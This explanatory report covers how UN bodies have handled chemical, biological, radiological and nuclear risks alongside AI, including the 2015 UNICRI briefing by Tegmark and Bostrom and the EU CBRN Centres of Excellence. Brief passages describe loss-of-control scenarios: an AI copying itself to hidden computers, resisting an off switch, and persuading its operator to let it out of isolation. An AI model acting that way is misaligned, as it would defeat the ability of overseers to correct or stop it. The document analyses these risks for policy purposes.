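# How UN Bodies Have Handled AI and Superintelligence Alongside Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Risks

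## Which UN bodies deal with dangerous technologies, and what each can do

Several United Nations (UN) bodies deal with technologies that could cause harm on a very large scale, but none is responsible for all of them. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. Since then, different organs with very different powers have taken up chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear material, terrorism and now artificial intelligence (AI), and several can address the same subject in the same year. AI entered the UN's weapons discussions partly through a small crime research institute, which included a briefing on superintelligent AI in an October 2015 meeting about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By September 2026 the Security Council was hearing from the heads of AI companies about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

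### The dangers and the words for them

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. UN bodies use the term for materials, weapons and incidents, whether the harm comes from an attack, an accident or nature. A nerve agent attack, a leak at a chemical plant and an epidemic are all CBRN incidents. A radiological device scatters radioactive material, while a nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atoms.

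Superintelligence means AI whose abilities greatly exceed those of humans across nearly all fields. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Loss of control does not require superintelligence, though people often confuse the two. An AI system of fairly modest ability could also escape its operators' control, for instance by copying itself to computers they do not know about. The worry with a superintelligent system is that its operators might have no way to regain control.

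AI relates to CBRN risk in two ways. Someone with bad intentions might use an AI system to help make a weapon, or the system might itself be the hazard if people lose control of it, even with no terrorist or hostile state involved. Limiting who can get dangerous instructions helps prevent weapon-making but does very little to prevent loss of control.

Three shared fears explain why diplomats came to discuss these dangers together. The first concerns non-state actors, which are people or groups, such as terrorist organisations, that do not act for a government. Chemical and biological technology has become easier for both states and non-state actors to get, according to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's arms control institute in Geneva. The institute judges that this easier access, together with the recent use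 of chemical weapons in Ukraine, makes the chemical and biological threat the worst since the cold war. The second fear concerns dual-use knowledge, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends. For example, the methods for developing a vaccine overlap with those for altering a pathogen, and a capable AI model can help with both. The third fear is that one country's carelessness can harm its neighbours.

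The comparison with nuclear controls is limited because they depend largely on uranium and plutonium being scarce, physical and countable, while a finished AI model is a file that can be copied at almost no cost. But training the most capable models takes large data centres, which outsiders can find and count, so the comparison may hold better for building these models than for tracking them afterwards.

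### What the organs may do

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Under the UN Charter, it can discuss almost anything and recommend action to states, but it cannot order them to act. Its decisions are binding within the UN, where it sets the budget and creates new bodies. In August 2025 it used that power to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. The Global Dialogue on AI governance, a meeting of all member states, first took place in Geneva in July 2026.

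Even within the UN, a request from the General Assembly may produce no result. The General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (resolution 79/73, 2024) asked the Secretary-General to assess UNIDIR's financial needs. The assessment came the same month and, according to UNIDIR, found a case for funding five more posts from the UN's regular budget. A funding crisis followed in early 2025. By mid-2026 the institute had not gained the posts and was arguing for exemption from a 20 per cent cut to the small amount it received from the regular budget.

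The Security Council has fifteen members and much stronger powers. Article 39 of the Charter lets it determine that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. After making that finding, the Council can use Chapter VII to impose sanctions and other measures short of force (Article 41) or authorise force (Article 42). Member states agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, which leaves the Council wide discretion. The Council used that discretion in 2004 to adopt resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

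A binding decision by the Security Council needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The veto does not apply to a vote on whether to hold a meeting, because that vote is procedural. The Council can therefore discuss AI whenever nine members want to, but any permanent member can block a binding rule on it, including China and the United States, the two countries furthest ahead in building AI. Governments would carry out such a rule, so it would normally reach companies through the laws of the countries where they operate.

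Treaty bodies have a narrower reach, because each applies one agreement to the states that have joined it. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention meet to review its ban, but they have no inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspectors, and so does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Both are formally independent organisations with ties to the UN. No UN treaty gives anyone a comparable right to enter an AI laboratory or examine a model.

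The research institutes sit below these bodies. They carry out studies, run training and hold meetings. The two most relevant here are UNIDIR and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) in Turin, which organized the 2015 briefing. Neither can oblige a state to do anything.

### Outputs in order of force

What comes out of these bodies ranges from an afternoon's discussion to a rule with inspectors behind it. In rising order of force:

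1. A side event is a meeting in the margins of an official UN session. It takes no decisions and binds nobody.
2. A report puts findings or proposals on record. States may ignore it.
3. A non-binding resolution states what the members of a body collectively recommend. Even those that voted for it remain legally free to do otherwise.
4. A political commitment is a promise by named states about their own conduct, without legal force. States have made one on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas, for example, and a follow-up conference took up recommendations from UNIDIR.
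5. A binding rule creates a legal duty, either for the parties to a treaty or, when the Security Council decides under Chapter VII, for all member states.
6. A rule with verification adds a way of checking, by inspection or other means, that a state or company keeps to it.

The middle of this order is debatable, since a resolution backed by 150 states may carry more weight than a pledge by twenty. The difference between the top two steps is clearer. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are both binding, but only the chemical one has inspections. UNIDIR's plans for 2026 included strengthening the checks on the chemical industry and designing a verification mechanism for biological disarmament, which only the parties to the biological convention can adopt.

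The order reflects legal force, which can differ from practical effect. Chemical weapons have been under the strictest kind of rule since 1997, yet UNIDIR has reported their recent use in Ukraine. Even a report may give governments the vocabulary they later use in negotiations.

### Who runs and pays for UNICRI and UNIDIR

UNICRI grew out of a trust fund for work on "social defence", the period's term for preventing crime. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN organ for economic and social affairs, asked the Secretary-General to open the fund in 1965. The United Nations Social Defence Research Institute followed in Rome in 1968. ECOSOC adopted the institute's present statute, the *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (1989), which also gave it its current name. The institute later moved to Turin.

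The statute makes UNICRI an autonomous institute within the UN. Its board approves the work programme and the budget, and reports to ECOSOC through the Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice, a body of member states. UNICRI's *Governing Body* lists seven elected members, who serve in a personal capacity, and four who sit because of the office they hold. The Secretary-General nominates the seven, the Commission selects them and ECOSOC endorses the choice. One unusual criterion, according to UNICRI's *ECOSOC* (2019), is that the selection must take "due regard" of the institute's dependence on voluntary contributions.

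UNICRI's *Briefing by the Acting Director* (2025), a speech to ECOSOC, calls the institute an "exclusively voluntary funded entity". In 2017, the latest year for which this report has a list, UNICRI named as donors Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Thailand, the United States and the European Union, along with several private companies and foundations. It spends about $12 million a year, according to figures in the United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms* (2025), a set of reform proposals. The acting director told ECOSOC that UNICRI had produced more than 30 reports in two years and trained almost 6,000 people.

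France proposed UNIDIR in 1978 during disarmament talks at a special session of the General Assembly, and it opened in Geneva in 1980 within another UN institute. According to a United Nations history of its activities, the Assembly made it autonomous in 1982, and its statute took effect on 1 January 1985. The Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament also serves as its board of trustees.

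Unlike UNICRI, UNIDIR receives a grant from the UN's regular budget, about $786,000 in 2025. The grant pays for the director, one other senior post, quarterly briefings to diplomats and three events a year in poorer countries. Donors provided nearly all the rest of its $12.7 million revenue that year. UNIDIR emphasizes that all five permanent members of the Security Council contribute, which has some value because it must talk to all of them. But their contributions are small. UNIDIR's accounts show about $859,000 from the five together in 2025, including $20,000 from China. Germany gave almost $2 million and the European Union slightly more. Microsoft gave $250,000, more than any permanent member except the United Kingdom.

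The conditions on UNIDIR's funding matter more than the totals. Donors tied 44 per cent of their 2025 contributions tightly to particular uses and another 49 per cent loosely to programmes. UNIDIR could spend the remaining 7 per cent, about $910,000, as it chose, up from 5 per cent the year before. In an earlier report to UN member states, the institute had described the decline in unrestricted funding as a risk to its autonomy. These figures are evidence that donors influence which subjects UNIDIR studies, but not that they dictate its findings.

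Each body's mandate also limits which subjects it can take up. According to its *Mission and Statute*, UNICRI sets its activities by the priorities of the Crime Commission, so it can most easily take up subjects that look like crime problems. CBRN materials qualify because terrorists may seek them and smugglers may sell them. Loss of control of an AI system is a poor fit because there may be no offender. UNICRI's priorities for 2023 to 2026 include the responsible use of new technologies "to address crime and exploitation", which suggests a focus on police work and online abuse. UNIDIR's subject is international security, so it most readily takes up AI as a weapon, as part of a weapon or as a source of instability between states.

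Autonomy does not protect either institute from reorganisation. In September 2025 the Secretary-General proposed merging UNICRI into the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and UNIDIR into the Office for Disarmament Affairs, and promised to respect their research independence. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2026), a progress report on the reform from the following May, still included the plan for UNICRI. By the summer, the plan for UNIDIR was being described in softer terms. The United Nations (2026) reported that UNIDIR's board heard about closer integration of the institute's efforts with those of the disarmament office. The institute itself spoke of alignment while keeping the autonomy in its statute. On 3 September 2026 the Assembly endorsed another part of the plan, the merger of two UN training institutes, as one of them, the UNSSC (2026), announced.

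The bodies differ as much in what they can find out as in what they can order.

| Body | Legal power | Access to information | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Recommends to states; sets the UN budget and creates UN bodies | What states, UN staff and invited experts provide | Non-binding resolutions |
| Security Council | Can bind all member states under Chapter VII, subject to the veto | Briefings and members' own intelligence; can demand reports from states or send investigators | Meetings and statements; sometimes binding resolutions |
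| Meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention | Review one treaty among its parties | What the parties declare; no inspectors | Reports and agreed understandings |
| OPCW and IAEA | Apply specific agreements to the states that accept them | States' declarations and on-site inspections | Inspections and findings on compliance |
| UNICRI and UNIDIR | None over states | Published material, their own research and what others choose to share | Reports, training and events |
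| Scientific Panel on AI | None over states | Published research and what others choose to share | Reports |

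## The 2015 briefing on superintelligence at a CBRN meeting

UNICRI focuses on crime, but UN diplomats heard about superintelligence at one of its events, held in New York on 7 October 2015. Georgia's mission to the UN organised the side event with the institute, and most of it concerned national plans for reducing CBRN risks. Almost two hours in, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about advanced AI. UNICRI's write-up of the event, *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), reports 130 participants from more than 65 countries, about a third of the UN's membership.

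Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), published on 12 October, places the talk in the previous week, so some press reports that date the meeting to 14 October must be wrong. The mistake may come from *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015), a post by Tegmark, who spoke at the meeting and shared the recording on the 14th. The General Assembly's disarmament committee opened on 8 October, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee 2015* (2015), so many arms control diplomats were probably in New York already.

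### Why Georgia hosted it

The organisers added the AI briefing to a meeting that Georgia already had reason to hold, because Georgia's interest was in CBRN planning. It was the first country to adopt a national CBRN action plan with UNICRI's support, and it wanted others to follow. A year earlier, it had held a similar side event with UNICRI called "CBRN National Action Plans: Meeting the Challenges of International Security". UNICRI's *High-level Side Event at the Sixty-ninth Session* (2014) describes that event and does not mention AI. For the 2015 title, the organisers changed "Meeting" to "Rising to" and added "and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence".

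During the 2015 meeting, the Philippine ambassador, Lourdes Yparraguirre, announced the formation of the Group of Friends of CBRN Risk Mitigation and Security Governance on behalf of the Philippines, Morocco and Georgia. The Philippine mission reported this in *PHL Teams Up with Morocco and Georgia to Form UN Group* (United Nations, 2015). A "group of friends" at the UN is an informal set of states that promote a subject together, and this one hosted the next year's event with UNICRI. All three countries had regional secretariats of the CBRN Centres of Excellence, a programme that the European Union funded and UNICRI helped to run. The group meant to raise CBRN subjects at the UN, including in the Security Council, and to promote resolution 1540. The mission's list of the group's aims did not include AI.

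The two halves of the meeting overlapped at one point. Felix Villasanta, who ran the Philippine president's commission against organised crime, spoke about his country's action plan and a new bill to control trade in strategic goods, and said the Philippines would revisit the plan if new technologies made that necessary.

The idea of adding AI probably came from UNICRI. The institute had launched a programme on AI and robotics that year, according to its AI centre's web page. Irakli Beridze, the official who launched it, organised General Assembly events to look for links between traditional threats and new risks from AI, according to Global Initiative's profile *Irakli Beridze*.

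### Tegmark: learning from mistakes may come too late

Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. He was invited to speak "about how to avoid AI risk". He spoke first, starting at about 1:54:40 in the recording, and Bostrom followed at 2:14:30. The technology site Gizmodo quoted Bostrom at length, but for Tegmark it reported only the broad position the two men shared, that AI could do enormous good but could also get out of control quickly.

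Tegmark's writing from the period gives the reasoning behind that position. Societies usually learn to manage a technology through accidents, as when they developed fire extinguishers after fire and seat belts after cars. This works as long as the early accidents are small enough to recover from. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark argued that it fails for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, where a single mistake could be too many, so the safeguards have to come first. By this reasoning, AI belongs at a CBRN meeting even if terrorists never use it.

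In a paper that May, Tegmark (2015) had linked computing to nuclear danger more directly. He discussed how progress in computers allows better simulations of nuclear winter and affects the chance that a nuclear war starts by accident.

The premise most open to doubt in Tegmark's argument is that the first serious AI failure would be beyond repair. Even with nuclear weapons, governments have learned something from near misses. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. If AI systems fail often, visibly and on a small scale, and developers reliably fix the causes before building more powerful systems, then learning from mistakes still works and Tegmark's argument is much weaker. The argument is stronger if important faults stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to do great damage.

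### Bostrom: control has to come before capability

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and had published the book *Superintelligence* the year before. He based his talk on the idea of existential risk, which he defined as a risk of the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or of permanent and drastic damage to its future potential. A disaster that left survivors with no way to rebuild would also count.

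He told the delegates that human activity posed a far bigger threat over the next hundred years than natural disasters. Humanity has already come through earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, he said, whereas this century will bring "entirely new phenomena". A rough calculation makes the first half of that argument clearer. Our species has existed for perhaps 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a one per cent chance of ending it in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about two in a billion. The true natural risk is therefore probably much lower than one per cent a century. (The inference is a little weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived could make it.)

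No such calculation exists for technologies that nobody has built. Without a track record, past survival offers no reassurance about them, but this does not show that they are dangerous. Bostrom needed a separate argument to show that each technology was dangerous. For AI, he offered the control problem, which is how to make sure that a system much more capable than its makers does what they want.

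*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile published the following month, described the worry behind the briefing. An AI that could improve itself might quickly surpass human ability, which Bostrom's book calls an intelligence explosion. Humanity's fate would then depend on a more intelligent AI, roughly as the fate of gorillas now depends on people.

At the UN, Bostrom said that there were plausible scenarios in which superintelligent systems become very powerful, and that the solutions which "immediately spring to people's minds" fail on closer examination. One such solution is an off switch, but a system pursuing almost any goal would do worse at it if someone switched it off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to prevent that. Isolating the system may not help either, because it has to communicate with someone to be useful and might persuade that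 person to let it out. These examples do not prove that control is impossible. Bostrom called it an open problem, and a hard one because the solution has to exist before the system does.

The speed at which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it matters a lot because it affects how much testing researchers can do. If the change takes weeks, they get no second trial of methods that worked on the weaker system. If it takes many years, they can test their methods on each generation in turn, though they still have to ask whether methods that work on one will work on the next. The talk, as Gizmodo reported it, did not establish which is more likely.

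Bostrom's recommendations were modest given the scale of the risk he described. He wanted a research field devoted to the control problem that would attract leading mathematicians and computer scientists, and close cooperation between AI safety researchers and AI developers. He also asked everyone involved in long-range AI projects to adopt a "common good principle", under which they would develop superintelligence for the benefit of humanity and not for individuals or private companies. He addressed these requests mostly to scientists, funders and companies. He did not call for a treaty, inspections or a vote, so even a delegate convinced by the talk would have had little to propose to a UN body.

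### Different accounts of the same meeting

Accounts of the day differed in what they emphasized. UNICRI presented the AI part as a briefing on the current and likely future capabilities of AI and autonomous robotics. The specific danger it described was that terrorists could use autonomous systems to deliver CBRN materials. It did not name Tegmark or Bostrom, or mention superintelligence. The Oxford Martin School led with Bostrom's warning about future technologies and treated the CBRN meeting as the setting for it. Gizmodo concentrated on superintelligence and left out the national action plans.

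UNICRI's concern about delivery had some basis in recent events. In April 2015 a drone carrying radioactive material landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, and French authorities had reported drones over nuclear sites at night the previous winter. The slides *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016) later used both cases. But a person can fly a small drone remotely without AI, so the incidents are better evidence about drones than about AI.

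In a 2014 article quoted by Gizmodo, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and two other scientists wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". UNICRI's summary deals with who controls AI, which suits the institute's mandate. Oxford, by contrast, had reason to publicise its professor, and a technology site had reason to cover superintelligence because its readers would click on it.

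Those ordinary motives are enough to explain the differences. UNICRI wrote openly about superintelligence and existential risk eight weeks later, so it does not appear to have been hiding the subject or to have thought it disreputable. But an official who read only UNICRI's summary would have learned that terrorists might use robots, and nothing about the control problem. We cannot tell from these accounts what the delegates thought of the talks.

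### Reactions in the autumn of 2015

Gizmodo was enthusiastic. It wrote that superintelligence might be decades away, but that it was never too early to start working on a possible existential risk. Bostrom's ideas already had famous supporters, including Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

Khatchadourian found that many leading AI researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral problems. They were objecting to his views in general, not to the UN meeting. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Another researcher compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft thought the debate was really about religion.

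Some of these objections are stronger than others. Lanier's is about why people believe in the danger, but people can believe a true thing for bad reasons. The comparison with Mars is about timing. It would be strong if the control problem could be solved quickly, because the work could then wait, but Bostrom argued that the work would be slow and had to be finished in advance. Khatchadourian also noted that AI systems in 2015 could barely guide a robot to open a door, but that is a weak basis for predicting later decades.

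The complaint about distraction is harder to dismiss, and campaigners at the UN were making a version of it within two weeks. On 20 October the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots brought experts there to argue for rules on autonomous weapons. AzVision's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warns UN of threat* (2015) reported AI professor Toby Walsh's remarks to journalists that "Terminator" was perhaps fifty years away, while some worrying weapons were only a few years off at most. Walsh's group wanted formal talks on human control of weapons, and governments could agree to them on a set date in November. Diplomats have limited time, so for a delegate choosing between the two subjects that autumn, the weapons were the more practical choice, whichever danger was larger.

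### The Hague, and New York again

The October meeting produced no decision, recommendation or agreed text on AI. The joint statement that Yparraguirre read out there founded the Group of Friends. UNICRI's AI programme already existed, and the institute was describing it as new. The meeting gave the programme an audience among diplomats, and the Group of Friends soon took up AI too. Beridze later quoted the group's chair, the Georgian ambassador Kaha Imnadze, as speaking by 7 December of raising international awareness of AI's current and future capabilities.

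The next briefing took place on 30 November 2015 in The Hague, during the annual conference of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. UNICRI organised it with the OPCW and the Hague Security Delta (HSD), a Dutch network of security companies, public bodies and researchers. About 80 delegates attended, according to HSD (2015). Hamid Ali Rao, the OPCW's deputy head, suggested that autonomous machines could detect chemicals in places too dangerous for inspectors. A speaker from Britain's defence laboratory discussed ever smaller drones, and a professional drone pilot talked about how terrorists could use one.

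Bostrom's institute was represented again. HSD's *Conference of States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015), the preliminary programme, lists a slot for a speaker from either his institute or Tegmark's. Niel Bowerman of the Future of Humanity Institute filled it, and told the delegates that the control problem had to be solved before the capability problem. This time UNICRI reported the concern, writing in its news item *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) that advances towards artificial general intelligence or "Artificial Super-Intelligence" might pose societal risks "of an existential nature". UNICRI was relaying what experts had said, and the states at the conference had not adopted the statement.

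The follow-up took place in New York on 29 September 2016, as the invitation, UNICRI's *High-level Side Event on CBRN Risk Mitigation* (2016), shows, though it is usually listed under October, including by UNICRI. The Group of Friends was now a host, with 14 member countries, and the subject was terrorism. More than 120 delegates attended. The speakers on technology included Landon Downs, president of the quantum computing software company 1QBit, and experts from the FBI and Yale, in place of the two academics worried about superintelligence who had spoken in 2015.

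Terrorism was a more pressing concern than superintelligence. In *CBRN Risk Mitigation in the Context of Combatting Terrorism*, Gonzalez (2016) spoke for the Security Council's committee on resolution 1540 and reminded the meeting that the Islamic State group had already used chemical weapons in Iraq. The panel discussed AI together with tiny drones, biological threats and cyber security. UNICRI later repeated its 2015 sentence about terrorists and delivery mechanisms almost word for word in *The UN Group of Friends on Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN)* (2016), and again did not mention superintelligence.

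At this second meeting, UNICRI said it was opening an AI centre in The Hague and a separate centre in Geneva to work with industry on security risks. It also announced a cooperation agreement with the FBI on biotechnology. The Group of Friends promised to give the disarmament committee a statement on national action plans and to submit a draft resolution to the General Assembly in 2017. UNICRI did not connect either text with AI in its report.

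Two months later UNICRI and the OPCW briefed the chemical weapons conference a second time. OPCW's *Emerging Technologies and the CWC* (2016) describes the theme as mobile data collection, big data and AI, mainly as tools for inspectors and investigators. Downs spoke again, along with experts from the IAEA and the Dutch forensic institute. Beridze presented slides on drones, development goals and the new centre. One slide was headed "An Existential Risk?", and the next covered the international legal framework.

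## How UNICRI helps countries plan for CBRN risks

The action plan that Georgia promoted at the 2015 meeting came out of the CBRN Centres of Excellence, an EU-funded programme that UNICRI helps to run. The centres are regional networks of officials and experts, not laboratories, and each has a small office. The EU launched the programme in May 2010 to cover every kind of CBRN risk, so the same network may deal with both smuggled chemicals and bird flu.

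The EU designed it in reaction to an earlier programme, Tacis, which had worked on nuclear safety in the former Soviet Union. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Kan EU:s initiativ om kompetenscentrum på ett ändamålsenligt sätt bidra till att* (2014), the Swedish edition of an audit, officials in Brussels had made the decisions in Tacis. Recipient countries had little stake in the projects, and there was a high risk that the results would not last once EU money stopped. In the new programme, countries join voluntarily and propose projects themselves.

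The auditors thought UNICRI was a sensible partner. It knew about crime, had experience training officials abroad, and could use the UN's diplomatic network to persuade governments to join. The programme also needed a UN body because it asks governments about sensitive security matters, and a ministry may not want to tell the EU that its laboratories are poorly guarded. In its replies to a second audit, the European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018), the European Commission acknowledged that partner countries had taken a while to share such information.

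### From focal point to project

On paper, a country goes through five steps:

1. The government names a national focal point, the official who represents it in the programme, and sets up a national team from ministries, agencies and research bodies. UNICRI helps with both.
2. The team looks for gaps with a questionnaire of about 300 questions, such as whether the country has laws on the safety and security of CBRN materials. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote the questionnaire and helps countries to fill it in.
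3. The team drafts a national action plan, which ranks the gaps and sets out measures to close them. Helping with the drafting was originally UNICRI's job, but by 2017 the JRC was running workshops on the plans as well.
4. The focal points of a region meet, usually twice a year, to find needs they share and discuss projects. UNICRI organises these round tables. It also employs a coordinator in each regional secretariat, while the host country appoints the secretariat's head.
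5. The Commission chooses the projects and hires organisations to carry them out, mostly public bodies from EU member states. UNICRI helps to monitor the work.

Most projects provide training. Some also supply equipment or help to draft laws.

Countries can take these steps out of order, because the Commission does not require a questionnaire or a plan before it funds a project. The first projects started in January 2013. At the end of that year, only five countries had at least a draft plan.

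UNICRI used to have a larger role. It managed the first 19 projects, under UN rules that let non-profit organisations anywhere in the world take part. The Commission took over the management of later projects in 2012 because some EU member states wanted more work for their own experts and more recognition of the EU as the donor. UNICRI also produced the first needs assessment tool, but the Commission judged it too complex for the administrations that had to use it. In March 2013 the Commission gave the task to the JRC, whose simpler version became generally available in early 2014. UNICRI kept the work that depends most on governments' trust. In November 2024, for example, it hosted the 22nd round table of the ten countries of South-East and Eastern Europe at its Turin headquarters (UNICRI, *Strategising 2025 CBRN plans in the South East and Eastern Europe region*, 2024).

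### Georgia's plan

Georgia was the first partner country to name a focal point and set up a formal national team, according to UNICRI's *Outstanding Achievements of the Georgian CBRN Coordination Council* (2024). In 2013 it offered to host its region's secretariat in Tbilisi. The prime minister created a council of the relevant ministries and agencies, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs chaired, and the government adopted a national strategy in February 2014. Officials then held workshops to turn the strategy into specific actions, and experts from UNICRI and the US government advised them on request. The council approved the resulting action plan on 10 March 2015, as UNICRI's *Official Approval of the Georgian CBRN National Action Plan* (2015) records.

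The plan covered 2015 to 2019. It was meant to combine separate efforts at prevention, detection, preparedness and response into a single approach. The European Court of Auditors counted 30 priorities and 118 specific measures in it, but did not publish the full list.

Georgia did not use the programme's needs assessment method, possibly because the JRC's questionnaire became available at about the time the government adopted its strategy. Georgia's plan is therefore good evidence of what a committed government can do with UN and American advice, but it provides little evidence about whether the questionnaire works. UNICRI calls Georgia the first partner country to adopt a plan, while the auditors called it one of the first.

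The plan's best-documented benefit is that it helped Georgia deal with donors. At a special meeting in November 2017, Georgia gave them a list of its needs. Two EU member states offered help with emergency medical response, civil protection and the training of military CBRN units. A major donor from outside the EU said it would align all its future CBRN assistance with the plan.

Georgia has since adopted a second strategy, for 2021 to 2030, and further plans for 2021 to 2023 and 2024 to 2026. No plan covered 2020. The State Security Service now chairs the council. In December 2024 the council led a tabletop exercise, in which officials talked through their response to an imagined radiological and nuclear accident or attack. The current plan calls for such exercises, according to the EU Global Threats programme (2025). The council also reviewed the year's work that month (Agenda.ge, 2024).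 It received another progress report at its next session, with American and EU officials present, according to 1TV's *SSSG organises 9th session of Interagency Coordination Council for CBRN threats*. These are the government's own accounts of its progress, so they are good evidence that the council still meets and follows the plan, but much weaker evidence that Georgia is safer.

### Countries, plans and money

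By October 2015 the programme involved more than 50 countries in eight regions, with secretariats in Algeria, Georgia, Jordan, Kenya, Morocco, the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, according to UNICRI. The EU Global Threats programme's *EU CBRN Risk Mitigation Centres of Excellence* puts the current number at 63, still in eight regions. It doesn't give a budget or the number of plans, so the auditors' figures from October 2017 are still useful.

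Of the 58 partner countries at that time, 57 had a focal point and 46 had a national team, but only 26 had finished the needs assessment and 18 had a national action plan. Four of the 18 had written their plans without the questionnaire. Two years earlier, the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 17/2014* (2015) had encouraged the Commission to promote both the questionnaire and the plans in every partner country.

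Planning is voluntary, and some governments lacked the political will or stability to do it. Others wanted help but could not get it. The JRC cut the staff time it gave the programme from 200 person-months in 2015 to 105 in 2017, and countries waited 19 months on average for a workshop.

The EU budgeted €109 million for 2009 to 2013 and €130 million for 2014 to 2020, so the yearly average fell from about €22 million to €19 million while the number of countries grew. The network is the EU's largest civilian security programme abroad, and its yearly budget in that period was bigger than UNICRI's total yearly spending. But €19 million divided among 58 countries is only about €330,000 each a year, including the cost of running the network. By 2025 the EU had supported more than 100 projects, according to EU CBRN Centres of Excellence's *15 Years of International Cooperation through the EU CBRN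 Risk Mitigation Centres* (2025).

### What the auditors found

For the 2014 report, the European Court of Auditors read documents, interviewed EU and UNICRI staff, and visited the secretariats in Rabat and Amman. The projects were too new to have results, so the auditors assessed whether the programme could reduce CBRN risks. They concluded that it could, although several parts were unfinished. The secretariats lacked technical expertise. In the first round of project selection, the Commission, the JRC and UNICRI had merged some proposals and dropped others without always telling the countries that had made them. This is a serious fault because the programme is built on countries' own choices. The Commission accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it now regularly discussed its funding criteria with the countries.

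For the second, more extensive audit, the auditors visited Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon between February and October 2017, interviewed 15 project beneficiaries and surveyed people across the programme. Only five of the eight secretariats and 11 of the 18 sampled focal points replied to the survey.

The European Court of Auditors concluded that the programme had helped mitigate CBRN threats, but also that a lack of clear objectives and relevant indicators had made it impossible to assess whether countries had become better prepared. It is hard to see how both findings can be firm. The evidence for the first is mostly activity, such as new national teams, training and exercises. It also includes some legal changes, such as a 2015 amendment to Zambia's counter-terrorism law that led to a national centre with CBRN responsibilities. These steps plausibly reduce risk, but the auditors had no way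 to measure how much.

They also criticised the Commission for funding proposals on a first-come, first-served basis rather than by risk. The EU's intelligence centre considered chemical incidents the most likely kind, yet only five of 66 projects dealt exclusively with chemicals. Similarly, the questionnaire gave countries too little guidance on how to identify and rank risks, so a country could fill it in carefully and still not know which of its gaps was the most dangerous.

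The Commission accepted all the recommendations, including one to build risk assessment into the questionnaire and the plans, but it rejected the finding that it had failed to concentrate money where the risks to the EU were greatest. It argued that many of the mixed CBRN projects also covered chemicals, and that a disease such as Ebola could reach Europe from far away. It also said it could guide countries' discussions but could not force a subject on them.

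The first two points are fair. The third is a real drawback of the programme's design. Governments cooperate partly because they can choose their own projects, and they may not choose the ones that reduce risk the most.

The Commission gave one example of the network in use. In March 2018, the focal point in Burkina Faso learned that someone had stolen radiological material and immediately contacted his counterpart in Mali to discuss what to do at the border. This is only an anecdote, but counting meetings and courses would not reveal this kind of result.

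The auditors also recommended more regional exercises, and several have followed. In 2025 more than 150 police officers, medics and other responders from ten countries took part in an exercise on a cross-border CBRN incident, according to EU4Moldova. The EU Global Threats programme reports that a project running until November 2027 has held exercises in Cambodia, Zambia, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

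The European Commission's *Evaluation of CBRN risk mitigation interventions* (2025) covered eight projects from 2015 to 2023, drawing on more than 75 interviews and 11 field missions in 13 countries. It found that the projects provided practical training and improved cooperation between agencies. The results lasted best where countries made them part of their own systems and budgets, while staff turnover and equipment upkeep caused problems. Some national action plans, which are supposed to tell donors what a country needs, were so weak that projects had to rely on international standards instead. The Commission published this evaluation of its own programme, so it is less independent than the two audits.

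### Training people to prosecute CBRN crimes

Some of the recent training prepares investigators to collect evidence from a contaminated site after an attack or a smuggling case, and prosecutors to explain that evidence in court. This is closer to UNICRI's original subject than epidemics or industrial accidents are.

Ukraine took part in a six-month training programme under a project called From CBRN Crime Scene to Courtroom. It ended in June 2025 with a three-day course at UNICRI in Turin, where 16 Ukrainians qualified as national trainers, according to EU Reporter. They spent two days on theory, including how adults learn, and one day practising on each other. By August 2026 UNICRI had also reported on THEMIS, a tabletop exercise on investigating and prosecuting CBRN crimes in Ukraine, and on work to help the country make such acts criminal offences.

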